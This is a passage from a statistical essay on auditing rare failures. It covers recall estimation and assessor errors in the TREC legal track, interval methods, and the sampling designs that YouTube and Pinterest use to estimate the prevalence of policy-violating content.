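| Topic | Weight where no team listed the message | Judged relevant there at first | After appeals | Estimated total before appeals | Estimated total after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201, prepay transactions | 292 | 72 | 1 | 22,800 | 1,524 |
| 202, transactions under an accounting rule | 217 | 41 | 3 | 11,400 | 3,801 |
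| 203, financial forecasts | 254 | 10 | 0 | 3,400 | 1,685 |
| 204, destruction of documents | 204 | 18 | 3 | 4,600 | 3,163 |
| 205, energy schedules and bids | 445 | 82 | 11 | 72,500 | 26,839 |
| 206, contacts with financial analysts | 253 | 83 | 55 | 23,100 | 15,695 |
| 207, football and gambling on it | 212 | 3 | 1 | 7,500 | 8,454 |

The estimate fell in every topic except 207, where the subject was easy to recognise and reviewers made few false positives in the big stratum. Professional review firms handled topics 203, 204 and 207, and their counts in that stratum were lower from the start. The topics varied too much in difficulty to credit the firms with the whole difference.

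### Three documents with weights near 8,000

The track's batch task used a sampling rule closer to the score-based audits described at the start. It covered 6,910,192 scanned documents from tobacco companies, which participating systems ranked by likely relevance. The organisers gave document $d$ the inclusion probability

$$p(d) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{5000} + \frac{C}{\text{best rank of } d}\right),$$

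where the best rank is the highest position that any system gave the document, and $C$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to the 2,500 documents that reviewers could judge. The typical value of $C$ was about 6. A document whose best rank was 1,000 then had a weight of about 160, and one ranked a millionth had a weight of about 4,900. The term 1/5000 ensured that even documents that no system ranked had some chance of selection.

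For topic 51, reviewers finished only 1,500 of the 2,500 documents, which raised the largest weights to more than 8,000. The estimate was 26,404 relevant documents, and three documents, each judged by a different reviewer, accounted for about 24,300 of that total. Hedin and colleagues examined the three and concluded that all were probably false positives. Without them, the estimate would have been about 2,100.

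Judgments from earlier years had put the total for this topic at 95, which is probably too low because those evaluations did not sample the full collection. The same search can look good or useless depending on which set of judgments is used. A keyword query negotiated by the mock parties had 89% recall under the old judgments and 2% under the new ones.

The overview says that misjudging 1% of a collection this large could shift the estimate by several thousand. The shift could be larger, since 1% of 6.9 million is 69,000. An error that size matters little for a topic with a million relevant documents, but it would account for almost all of the estimate for a topic with a few hundred.

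Hedin and colleagues argue that comparisons between systems should remain valid despite such errors, because every system faces the same judgments. In a study of another TREC track, *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff (2010) found that averages were robust but that reviewers' errors could greatly affect how systems ranked. Topic 201 supports the more cautious view, since appeals reversed the order of two systems. Clearwell's recall rose from 6.1% on the first judgments to 48.9% after appeals, while Waterloo's rose from 3.6% to 77.8%.

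### Why appeals correct errors in one direction

The appeals improved the estimates. The Topic Authorities upheld at least 70% of each team's appeals, and more than 90% for ten of the 24 submissions. But the teams chose which judgments to contest, and their scores depended on the result.

A team could raise its recall by showing that a message it had listed was relevant after all, or that a message it had left out was not. It had nothing to gain by pointing out a relevant message it had missed. If no team listed a message and the reviewer also called it irrelevant, nobody had a reason to appeal, even if all of them were wrong. In the stratum with the largest weights, which held the messages no team had listed, appeals could therefore remove false positives but were very unlikely to add relevant messages that reviewers had overlooked. This lowers the estimated total and raises every team's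 recall.

The teams also knew each document's chance of selection, so they could see which appeals would change their scores most. They appealed at very different rates. In topic 201, Waterloo appealed 95% of the judgments that conflicted with its own, Clearwell 17% and Pittsburgh none. Topic 206 drew so few appeals that Hedin and colleagues consider its results unreliable. About 89% of the topic's final estimate comes from the 55 messages still counted as relevant in the stratum that no team listed.

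For topic 201, the remaining bias is probably much smaller than the error that the appeals removed, because relevant messages are so rare in the big stratum that reviewers had few to overlook. If reviewers missed about half of the relevant messages there, as they apparently did among the messages that only Waterloo listed, the sample would contain perhaps one more relevant message, which would add about 292 to the total.

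Conference participants discussed rechecking heavily weighted documents that reviewers had called relevant, before releasing any results. This would have caught the three tobacco documents, and it does not depend on the teams' interests. But it too corrects only false positives.

### A second review of a random subsample

*Assessor error in stratified evaluation* (Webber, Oard and colleagues, 2010) proposed having a more authoritative reviewer check a random sample of the first judgments, so that the correction does not depend on which judgments someone chose to appeal. The auditor uses the results to estimate the error rates and correct the total. Hedin and colleagues cite the paper to warn that their own intervals allow for sampling error only. If reviewers made mistakes that nobody appealed, the true value could lie outside those intervals.

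The random check has to include documents that the first reviewer called irrelevant. Suppose that, in a stratum of $N$ documents, the first reviewer judges $n$ and calls $r$ of them relevant. The second reviewer checks a random part of each group and finds that a share $q$ of the "relevant" documents and a share $s$ of the "irrelevant" ones are really relevant. The corrected estimate for the stratum is

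$$\hat T_h = \frac{N}{n}\left[\,r q + (n-r)s\,\right].$$

This is correct on average if the second reviewer is always right. The discussion of Pinterest covers formulas for cases where the auditor already knows the error rates.

The second review can take a lot of work, as in the big stratum of topic 201. Rechecking all 72 messages that the first reviewers called relevant would take little time and would remove nearly all of the false positives. But they called another 1,784 messages irrelevant. If the Topic Authority checked a random 200 of these, each would have a weight of about 2,600, so finding a single overlooked message would more than double the estimated total for the topic. Finding none would not rule out overlooked messages. If 1.5% of the 1,784 were relevant, a check of 200 would still find none about one time in twenty, and the estimate would then be about 7,800 too low.

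This second check is also an audit for rare misses, so the Topic Authority could sample more heavily from the messages that look most likely to be relevant and reweight the results.

The authoritative reviewer can also be wrong. Repeated judgments in the track give some idea of how much reviewers disagree about relevance. In 2008, new reviewers judged about 62% of the documents that earlier reviewers had called relevant to be relevant, along with 18% of those previously called irrelevant. The 18% is probably higher than it would be for randomly chosen documents, because many of the documents previously called irrelevant had ranked well in earlier searches.

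### Intervals for recall

Even with perfect reviewers, recall is harder to estimate than a total. The weighted total is right on average, but the recall estimate is a ratio of two estimates and can be biased.

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search retrieves 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. True recall is 25%. An auditor samples 100 documents from each group. On average, the sample from the unretrieved group contains three relevant documents, which would give the correct recall. If it contains one, estimated recall is about 50%, and if it contains none, which happens about 5% of the time, estimated recall is 100%. These high estimates outweigh the low ones, so the average estimate is 31%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own searches a perverse reason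 to take small samples, since a small sample is less likely to contain a relevant document that the search missed.

The usual interval often fails to show this uncertainty. Webber compared nine methods for computing 95% intervals in three simulated settings. Each setting had 1,000 populations, and he drew 1,000 samples from each population. He fitted the legal setting to the sizes, prevalences and recall values in the TREC data for 2008 and 2009.

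| Method | Share of intervals containing true recall, legal setting | Average width, legal setting | Share containing true recall, small collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple binomial, which ignores unequal sampling | 70% | 0.13 | 93% |
| Normal approximation | 86% | 0.23 | 93% |
| Normal, adding one to each count | 90% | 0.27 | 95% |
| Normal, adding two to each count | 83% | 0.24 | 93% |
| Koopman's interval for a ratio of proportions | 95% | 0.27 | 97% |
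| Beta distribution with a Jeffreys prior | 95% | 0.28 | 92% |
| Beta-binomial, uniform prior | 95% | 0.26 | 95% |
| Beta-binomial, "most conservative" prior | 95% | 0.28 | 95% |
| Beta-binomial, half prior | 95% | 0.28 | 95% |

Confidence intervals based on the normal approximation, which the track used for its official results, missed the true recall an average of 14% of the time in the legal setting, instead of the intended 5%. They worked well in many populations but failed badly in some, and an auditor cannot tell from the sample which kind of population it came from.

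Webber recommends the beta-binomial interval with the half prior, which was the most consistent and the best balanced between misses above and below. The method adds half a relevant and half an irrelevant document to each stratum's sample counts. This gives a probability for every possible number of relevant documents in the stratum. A computer draws one number for each stratum from these probabilities, calculates recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

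In the big stratum of topic 201, with one relevant message in 1,927, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval from −280 to 865 relevant messages, even though a count can't be negative. The half prior gives about 30 to 1,360. For Waterloo's recall, the recalculated normal interval is 48.5% to 107%, and the half-prior interval is 45.1% to 92.8%.

The normal approximation can leave out a whole stratum, as it did in many of the equal-split audits described earlier. In topic 203 it left out a stratum of 558,374 messages because none of the 2,200 sampled from it counted as relevant after appeals. The official interval for the total number of relevant messages was 1,550 to 1,820. If the stratum had contained 500 relevant messages, about one sample in seven would still have contained none, and the total would have been well above that interval. For Waterloo's recall on this topic, the normal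 interval is 83.2% to 89.7%, while the half prior gives 62.3% to 88.1%.

The better interval is often wide. In a simulated population of five million documents with a total sample of 5,000, Webber found that assigning about 80% of the reviews to unretrieved documents gave close to the narrowest interval for recall across a range of searches. That split leaves few reviews for estimating how many of the retrieved documents are relevant. His method works by stratum and does not extend easily to designs like the batch task, in which every document has its own inclusion probability. The YouTube case covers intervals for such samples.

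All nine methods assume that reviewers make no mistakes. The half prior would have given a recall estimate of roughly 3% to 5% for Waterloo if applied to the first judgments in topic 201.

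## YouTube: how strongly to favour high scores

The TREC organisers made a tobacco document's chance of selection inversely proportional to its best rank, plus a small floor. A rule that favoured top-ranked documents more or less strongly would also have given an estimate that was right on average. Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, a 2019 post on a blog by Google data scientists, works out which rule gives the most precise estimate and describes how YouTube uses it to measure how many videos break its community guidelines.

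The population here is all videos, whether or not a filter has flagged them. The same design works for unflagged items alone, because the auditor only has to leave out items above the threshold, and the mathematics doesn't depend on how high the scores go. The scores used for sampling can also come from a classifier other than the one under audit. According to *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google commissioned from an MIT statistician, YouTube has several classifiers and scores its audit samples with one designed to flag videos broadly.

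Liu's rule of thumb is that a sample needs about 100 failures for the estimate to be within 20% of the truth. With 100 failures, the standard error is about a tenth of the estimate, so a 95% interval extends roughly 20% each way. In 2020, a little under 0.2% of YouTube views went to violating videos, so a uniform sample would need more than 50,000 reviews to contain 100 failures. Liu reports that for the rarer policies, uniform samples usually contained no failures.

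### The square-root rule

Let $p(v)$ be video $v$'s share of the population. (Unlike the earlier $p_h$, it is not a failure rate.) If every video counts equally, $p(v)$ is $1/N$. YouTube counts views, so $p(v)$ is the video's share of all views, and a violating video that a million people watch counts for far more than one that nobody sees. Let $f(v)$ be 1 if the video is a failure and 0 if not. The quantity to estimate is $\mu$, the sum of $p(v)f(v)$ over all videos.

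The auditor draws $n$ videos, choosing $v$ with probability $q(v)$ at each draw, and corrects each failure by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v_i)\,\frac{p(v_i)}{q(v_i)}.$$

This is importance sampling. In an audit where every output counts equally, $nq(v)$ is very nearly the output's inclusion probability, and $N\hat\mu$ is the sum of the weights of the failures found, as before. The variance is

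$$V(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{v} \frac{f(v)\,p(v)^2}{q(v)} - \mu^2\right].$$

Liu's post prints $1/N$ where it should have $1/n$, which would make the precision depend on the number of videos that exist instead of the number that people review. Liu follows Owen's notation, and Owen's lecture slides, *Monte Carlo* (2018), give the correct form.

The auditor wants the $q$ that makes the sum in the brackets smallest, but the sum contains $f$, which nobody knows before the review. Liu replaces $f(v)$ with $g(v)$, the share of failures among videos that have the same score as $v$. The problem is then to minimise $\sum g\,p^2/q$ while keeping the probabilities $q(v)$ adding up to one. With a Lagrange multiplier $\kappa$ for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to each $q(v)$ to zero gives

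$$-\frac{g(v)\,p(v)^2}{q(v)^2} + \kappa = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q(v) \propto p(v)\sqrt{g(v)}.$$

If one score band has 100 times the failure rate of another, an auditor should therefore sample it 10 times as heavily. For rare failures, this is almost exactly Neyman allocation.

Sampling 100 times as intensely may seem the natural choice, but it gains nothing in precision. If $q$ is proportional to $p\,g$, the sum in the brackets equals $\mu$, and it also equals $\mu$ under uniform sampling. More generally, if the auditor raises the failure rate to the power $a$, the sum is

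$$\left(\sum_v p\,g^{a}\right)\left(\sum_v p\,g^{1-a}\right),$$

which does not change when $a$ and $1-a$ swap places. The table applies this to the earlier example of a million unflagged outputs and 3,000 reviews, where the failure rates in the three bands were 2%, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

| Sampling intensity proportional to | Reviews of low scores | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
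|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform) | 2,700 | 1.1 | 356 |
| Failure rate to the power 1/4 | 2,460 | 2.7 | 266 |
| Square root of the failure rate | 2,036 | 7.2 | 242 |
| Failure rate to the power 3/4 | 1,393 | 17.4 | 266 |
| Failure rate | 711 | 32.4 | 356 |
| Failure rate to the power 5/4 | 269 | 45.5 | 564 |

Sampling in proportion to the failure rate finds 28 times as many failures as uniform sampling but does not estimate their number any more accurately. An operator who also wants examples of failures can sample in proportion to a power of the failure rate somewhat above the square root. A power of 3/4 finds more than twice as many failures as the square root and makes the standard error only 10% larger. With a power above 1, the estimate is worse than one from a uniform sample.

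In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press (2009) reached the same rule for airport screening. An airport wants to find one dangerous traveller by repeated secondary screening, and knows each person's prior probability of being that traveller. Screening people in proportion to that probability takes as many checks on average as screening them at random. Press attributes this to screeners repeatedly checking the same innocent people with high priors. The best strategy is to screen in proportion to the square root of the probability. Audit reviewers rarely see the same output twice, but an auditor who reviews too few low-scoring outputs has to give each of them a very large weight.

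### What YouTube gains

YouTube divides views into five strata, four by score and one for videos without a score, such as those uploaded just before the sample. Every day it draws views at random from each stratum. Barnett built a hypothetical population similar to YouTube's and allocated 4,000 daily reviews by the company's method. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Stratum | Share of views | Failure rate | Reviews | Failures found, on average | Failures in a uniform sample of 4,000 |
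|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 100% | 0.2% | 4,000 | 24.4 | 8.0 |

The high-risk stratum has 100 times the failure rate of the lowest-risk one, and reviewers check about ten times as large a share of its views. This design finds three times as many failures as a uniform sample, but its standard error is only 24% smaller (0.054 percentage points against 0.071). Liu reports a similar pattern in YouTube's own data, with more than three times as many failures in the sample and an interval a little over 30% narrower. A uniform audit would need about twice as many reviews to match that interval.

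If every failure counted equally, finding three times as many would narrow the interval by about 42%. But most of the additional failures come from the high-risk stratum, where each represents few views. In the lowest-risk stratum, which has a fifth of all failures, the design finds fewer failures than a uniform sample would and gives each a larger weight. That stratum contributes more than half of the variance.

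The gain depends on how well the score predicts failure. Under the square-root rule, the sum in the variance formula falls from $\mu$ to $(\sum p\sqrt g)^2$. This sum would be tiny if the score separated failures from non-failures perfectly, and would stay at $\mu$ if the score were unrelated to failure.

YouTube's published figures are precise mainly because it reviews so many views. Barnett's standard error for one day implies a margin of about ±0.011 points for a 91-day quarter of some 364,000 reviews, close to the ±0.010 that YouTube reported from the third quarter of 2020. A uniform sample of the same size would have had a margin of about ±0.015. (Barnett's conclusion gives the violation rate itself as 0.01%, but his own table puts it between 0.17% and 0.20%.)

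These margins don't account for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers marked one in every 1,000 harmless views as a violation, the estimate would rise by 0.1 percentage points, about ten times the margin. Barnett thinks errors are unlikely to be common, and he lists the company's safeguards, such as specialist advice for particular languages and a 14-day wait that leaves time for corrections. But he did not evaluate the reviewers' accuracy or see the underlying data. Liu's derivation also assumes that reviewers are always right.

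### Learning the failure rates from past audits

The square-root rule requires the failure rate at each score. The auditor usually can't use the score itself as that rate, because developers often train a classifier on data with extra failures added or harmless items removed, which shifts the scores.

The auditor can instead learn the rates from earlier audits, which supply pairs of scores and verdicts. The auditor can fit a smooth curve to these pairs with logistic regression, or group the scores into a few buckets and calculate the failure rate in each. With either method, if the earlier audits favored high scores, the auditor has to weight each old observation by the inverse of its sampling ratio. Liu also advises converting scores that run from 0 to 1 to log-odds before fitting a curve.

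Using buckets can go badly wrong when failures are rare. As with a small pilot, a bucket in which past audits found no failures gets an estimated rate of zero and no further reviews, so later audits can't correct the mistake. In the million-output example, the square-root design reviews 2,036 low-scoring outputs and finds no failures among them in about four audits out of five. An auditor who concluded that their failure rate was zero would stop reviewing low-scoring outputs. The estimates would then average 290 instead of 380, with a standard error of only 77, so the audit would look much more precise than before.

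Barnett considers it a strength of YouTube's method that it corrects early misconceptions about risk by shifting sampling toward any stratum where failures turn out to be common. This works only while the stratum still receives reviews. He also correctly remarks that a sample of one would give the right answer in a stratum with no failures, but an auditor can't tell from a small sample whether a stratum has no failures or just a few.

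YouTube probably avoids the trap for its overall rate because it sets each day's allocation from the previous 90 days. In Barnett's example, reviewers find no failures in the lowest-risk stratum on about one day in three, but over 90 days they would find about 94. This protection does not extend to a rare policy, or to a company that can pay for only 3,000 reviews a quarter.

A regression curve avoids an estimate of exactly zero by extending the trend from higher scores to lower ones. Under the rule, a rate that is wrong by a factor of 100 makes the sampling intensity wrong by a factor of only about 10. Even so, if the curve put the low band's rate at one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the audit would review 523 low-scoring outputs, and the standard error would be 403, which is worse than for a uniform sample. This error is most likely when low-scoring failures are of a different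 kind from those near the threshold, because the trend near the threshold is then a poor guide to the rate at low scores.

Rates can also change after the auditor has learned them. Liu warns that people who upload violating videos may learn to make ones that score low, and suggests using only recent data or giving older verdicts less weight. Barnett suggests that YouTube compare its 90-day averages with 30-day ones. At YouTube's volume, the shorter window would lose little precision. It would contain about 31 failures from the lowest-risk stratum, enough to estimate the rate there to within about 18% (one standard error) and so the sampling intensity to within about 9%.

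### Mixing in a uniform sample

The remedy for a wrongly estimated rate of zero is to draw part of the sample from the natural distribution $p$, whatever the learned rates imply. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed this for computer simulations, and Liu recommends it for audits under the name defensive importance sampling. If $\hat q$ is the distribution based on the learned rates, the auditor samples from

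$$q_\lambda(v) = \lambda\,p(v) + (1-\lambda)\,\hat q(v).$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, 30% of the reviews on average go to a uniform sample of the outputs and the rest follow the square-root rule. Since $q_\lambda(v)$ is at least $\lambda p(v)$, the ratio $p/q_\lambda$ is at most $1/\lambda$. In the million-output example, each reviewed output has a weight of 333 under a uniform audit, so the largest possible weight is 3,333 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 667 for $\lambda = 0.5$.

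The auditor should base each output's weight on its total chance of selection under the mixture, regardless of which part selected it. Owen points out that dividing by the probability from one part alone gives a higher variance.

Hesterberg generally uses values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, and says that results are not very sensitive to the choice unless $\lambda$ is near zero. The following table shows how the choice affects results on the million outputs in two cases, one where the learned rates are right and one where the auditor has learned a rate of zero for the low-scoring band.

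| $\lambda$ | Standard error, rates right | Reviews of low scores, rate wrongly zero | Standard error, rate wrongly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 242 | 0 | 77, with the average estimate 90 too low |
| 0.1 | 242 | 270 | 554 |
| 0.3 | 245 | 810 | 329 |
| 0.5 | 251 | 1,350 | 266 |

When the rates are right, even $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the standard error by only 4%. When one is wrongly zero, an audit with $\lambda = 0.1$ is still unbiased but less precise than a uniform one. Hesterberg recommends larger values when the learned distribution may be a poor match, and auditors of rare misses are usually in that position. With few past failures to learn from, an auditor should start near 0.5 and lower $\lambda$ only after low-scoring failures have appeared. That may take many audits, because with 1,350 low-score reviews per audit, reviewers would find a failure in that band in only about one audit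 in eight.

Pinterest guards against the same problem with a small minimum in its sampling formula. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* explains that this minimum also allows items without a score to be sampled.

### Repeated draws and unfinished reviews

The formula for $\hat\mu$ assumes that the auditor draws with replacement, so the same item can come up more than once. With a million outputs that count equally, repeats are rare, at about 10 of the 3,000 draws. They can be common when sampling by views, because a few popular videos can account for a large share of the views. A video with 1% of all views would come up about 40 times in 4,000 draws from the natural distribution, and allowing it into the sample only once would bias the estimate. Liu suggests splitting each video into several copies that share its probability, or drawing each video's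 number of appearances from a Poisson distribution and letting the sample size vary.

Unfinished reviews cause more trouble. When YouTube calculates its estimate, some of the sampled videos may still lack a verdict. If violating videos take longer to review, perhaps because a second person has to confirm them, the finished reviews include too few of them. No weighting can correct this, and Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

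Reviewers may also finish outputs with some scores sooner than others. A company that wants to remove harmful videos quickly will send the highest-scoring ones to reviewers first, so most of the missing verdicts will be for low scores. Dividing the weighted sum by the number of finished reviews then gives the wrong answer. Suppose in the million-output example reviewers finish everything near the threshold and in the middle band, but only half of the 2,036 low-scoring outputs. Dividing by the 1,982 finished reviews gives an average estimate of 507 failures, a third too high. Dividing by the original 3,000 gives 335, which is too low because half of the low-scoring failures are missing.

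Post-stratification solves this problem. The auditor calculates the failure rate separately in each score band, from the reviews actually finished there, and multiplies it by the band's known share of the population:

$$\hat\mu_{PS} = \sum_s \tilde p(s)\,\frac{\text{failures found in band } s}{\text{reviews finished in band } s}.$$

Here $\tilde p(s)$ is band $s$'s share of the population, which the auditor knows exactly because the classifier has scored every output. In the example, this estimator again averages 380. It requires that, within each band, whether a review is finished does not depend on whether the output is a failure. Liu thinks it is more robust than the simpler estimator even when that condition fails.

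Post-stratification also helps a little when no reviews are missing. The simpler estimator divides by the number of reviews expected in a band, so chance variation in the actual number adds to the error. Suppose the auditor expected 320 draws in the band near the threshold and got 290, six of them failures. The simpler estimator gives a total of about 188 failures in the band, and post-stratification gives 207.

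The best split of reviews for the post-stratified estimate is exactly Neyman's, which in an unflagged pile differs very little from the square-root rule.

### Intervals when a band shows no failures

Liu simulated a small example in which the auditor samples optimally and computes intervals with the normal approximation. With 1,000 reviews, the width of the interval depended heavily on how many failures the auditor happened to find in the low-risk band. When the auditor found none, the standard error calculated from the sample was on average 40% too small. This would happen in about half of 1,000-review samples, since Liu expects 6.7 failures in that band with 10,000 reviews, which implies 0.67 with 1,000. Even with 10,000 reviews, about a third of samples have five or fewer failures in the band, and their standard errors are at least 9% too small.

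Importance sampling makes this problem worse because it assigns fewer reviews to the bands where failures are scarce. When reviewers find no failures in such a band, the normal approximation leaves that band out, as it did with the large stratum in topic 203.

The Jeffreys interval keeps such a band in the calculation by adding half a failure and half a harmless item to every band, as Webber's half prior does. This can be far too much when failures are very rare. Half a failure among 2,036 low-score reviews represents about 220 failures in a band that has only 90. Liu prefers Yan and Su's stratified Wilson interval, in which the added counts depend on the width of the overall interval.

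Liu tested these methods on synthetic data made to resemble YouTube's, with five strata and 4,000 simulations for each sample size. Intervals from the normal approximation did poorly until samples reached about 100,000 reviews, mostly because too many lay entirely below the true rate. Jeffreys intervals contained the true rate too rarely in small samples, and those that missed it tended to lie above it. The stratified Wilson interval contained the true rate slightly more often than the stated 95%, and with about 25,000 reviews its misses were split fairly evenly between above and below.

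This result seems to conflict with Webber's simulations of legal searches, where adding half a count worked best. The difference probably comes from how many failures each stratum's sample is likely to contain. Adding half a failure changes little when a sample usually contains several, but it dominates the count when a sample usually contains none. Webber's coverage figures were also averages, which can hide poor results in a few populations. Liu does not claim that the stratified Wilson interval is best everywhere. Before choosing a method, an auditor can test it on a simulated pile with plausible failure rates.

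Using fewer, larger strata also makes empty ones less common. Liu suggests having enough strata to separate different failure rates, but few enough that each contains some failures and some harmless items. He cites textbook advice that going beyond five to ten strata adds little. Barnett tested this by splitting each of the four scored strata in his example in two, which reduced the standard error from 0.054 to 0.052 points, or about 4%. Larger strata also help when developers retrain the classifier, because fewer videos change strata and verdicts from before and after the change are easier to combine.

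## Pinterest: measured yield, uneven weights and an ageing score

Pinterest, a site where people collect and share images, gives every item its own chance of selection, based on the item's views that day and its score. YouTube instead divides views into five strata and samples at a single rate within each. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's system, which had run daily for over a year when the paper was written. A language model does most of the reviewing.

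Like YouTube, Pinterest samples from everything users viewed, flagged or not, and estimates the share of views that went to violating content. Its safety classifiers supply the scores, but an item can enter the sample whatever its score.

### One formula for every item

Let $C_j$ be the day's views of item $j$ and $s_j$ its score. The system computes

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\varepsilon), \qquad p_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k},$$

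where $p_j$ is the chance that any one draw picks item $j$. The paper's name for $w_j$ is "sampling weight", but it works the opposite way to the weights in the earlier cases. A larger $w_j$ makes an item more likely to enter the sample, so the item then counts for less in the estimate.

The exponent $\nu$ controls how much views matter. At 0, views have no effect, and at 1, an item with twice the views has twice the chance of being sampled. The exponent $\gamma$ does the same for the score, and values above 1 exaggerate differences between scores. The floor $\varepsilon$ keeps the chance above zero when the score is close to zero. An item too new to have a score gets a stand-in value, such as the day's median. In production, $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are both 1.

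The day's content can include tens of millions of items, too many to hold in memory at once, so the program goes through them one at a time. For each item, it draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and computes $-\log(U)/w_j$. It keeps the $m$ items with the smallest results, where $m$ is the day's review budget. Items with a large $w_j$ tend to have small results, so they are more likely to be kept.

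The estimate is a ratio of two weighted sums over the draws, with $Y_i$ equal to 1 if draw $i$ is a violation:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i}.$$

The numerator estimates the views of violating items and the denominator estimates all views, both up to a factor of $1/m$ that cancels. When $\nu$ is 1, the views in each draw's weight cancel too, leaving a weight proportional to $1/(s_i^{\gamma}+\varepsilon)$. With $\gamma = 1$, a violating item with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 1.25, and one with a score of 0.05 gets a weight of 20.

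### What the higher yield is worth

Dobi and colleagues compared a year of daily runs with sampling by views alone, for the same number of reviews. In three unnamed policy areas, the share of violations in the daily samples was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high as with sampling by views alone. YouTube's gain was a little over threefold.

Pinterest doesn't report how much narrower the production intervals became. Intervals are narrowest when all the violations found count equally, so the three gains could have narrowed them by at most 59%, 70% and 70%. YouTube's intervals narrowed by much less than the same limit allows.

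The system reviews between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day, depending on the policy area. Comparing two seven-day averages gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5.0% to 6.5% in the violation rate. The planning formula behind such figures, which Dobi and colleagues call a best case, assumes that each day's error is independent of the previous day's. They also say that in many areas sampling error changes the daily figure less than shifts in topic or in how the reviewing model labels borderline cases, and more reviews would not reduce those shifts.

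### Favouring high scores too strongly

Pinterest keeps its real violation rates confidential, so the paper also includes a simulation that anyone can repeat. It has 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations. Scores average 0.8 for violations and 0.2 for harmless items, with some overlap. For each value of $\gamma$, the simulation ran 500 audits of 10,000 draws each. The count for $\gamma = 2$ and the last column below are calculated from the paper's settings and results.

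| $\gamma$ | Violations in the sample | Effective sample size | Interval width, relative to $\gamma = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 190 | 4,300 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 510 | 800 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 2,000 | about 100 | 1.6 |

Raising $\gamma$ from 0, which ignores the score, to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. With $\gamma = 4$, a fifth of the sample was violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with $\gamma = 1$, and wider than with $\gamma = 0$.

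Harmless items cause most of this damage. With $\gamma = 4$, an item that scored 0.2 gets a weight of about 625, and one that scored 0.05 gets about 138,000. Items with such low scores are nearly all harmless in this simulation, so they add only to the denominator of the ratio. Most samples contain too few of them, which makes the denominator too small and the estimate too high. When a sample includes one or two more, the estimate drops sharply. The average estimate over the 500 audits was 7.5% too high. Owen points out that even with perfect knowledge of which items fail, a ratio estimator for a rare event works best when only half of the draws are failures.

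Pinterest could avoid this problem because its logs record the exact total number of views. For subgroups of content, the paper offers a version of the estimator that divides by the known total, so harmless items drop out of the calculation. With that version, the simulated interval for $\gamma = 4$ would be roughly half as wide as the one for $\gamma = 1$.

That would be a poor reason to choose $\gamma = 4$ in practice. Only about one simulated violation in 6,000 scores below 0.2. If real violations score low more often, they will get very large weights, and knowing the total number of views doesn't help. Dobi and colleagues advise choosing the smallest $\gamma$ that finds enough violations, which is sensible with either estimator.

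### What effective sample size leaves out

The third column of the table uses a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If $a_i = C_i/p_i$ is the weight of draw $i$, then

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of draws when the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. Owen's slides derive it by assuming that the reviewed values are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that the weights are fixed. The weighted average then has variance $\sigma^2\sum a_i^2/(\sum a_i)^2 = \sigma^2/\text{ESS}$, which is the variance of an ordinary average of ESS such values.

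The derivation of Kish's measure assumes that an item's weight is unrelated to its chance of being a failure. An audit that samples by score deliberately breaks this assumption by giving large weights to items that are unlikely to be failures. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, derives a version for surveys in which the weights and measurements are correlated. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* cautions survey practitioners about using Kish's measure in such designs.

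At $\gamma = 1$, the formula implies that 10,000 draws are equivalent to 4,300 draws by views alone, but the interval is as narrow as about 34,000 such draws would give. The paper's guide to setting up a new policy converts a target interval into a required effective sample size. In this simulation, an auditor who followed that rule would expect an interval 2.8 times as wide as the actual one and would order eight times as many reviews as needed.

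The same thing happens with the million unflagged outputs and 3,000 reviews.

| Design | Failures found, on average | Effective sample size | Reviews a uniform audit would need for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Equal split | 21.1 | 1,222 | 4,172 |
| Neyman | 7.2 | 2,438 | 6,497 |
| Mostly near threshold | 50.4 | 123 | 457 |

Kish's measure ranks the uniform audit first because it can never exceed the number of reviews, and a uniform audit always reaches that maximum. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) criticises this upper limit and also gives an example of the opposite error, where the measure is too high. Every item in the example is drawn with its natural probability, so all weights are equal and the measure stays at its maximum, even though the relative error of the estimate grows without limit as the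 event becomes rarer. A uniform audit would likewise get the maximum even if it found no failures.

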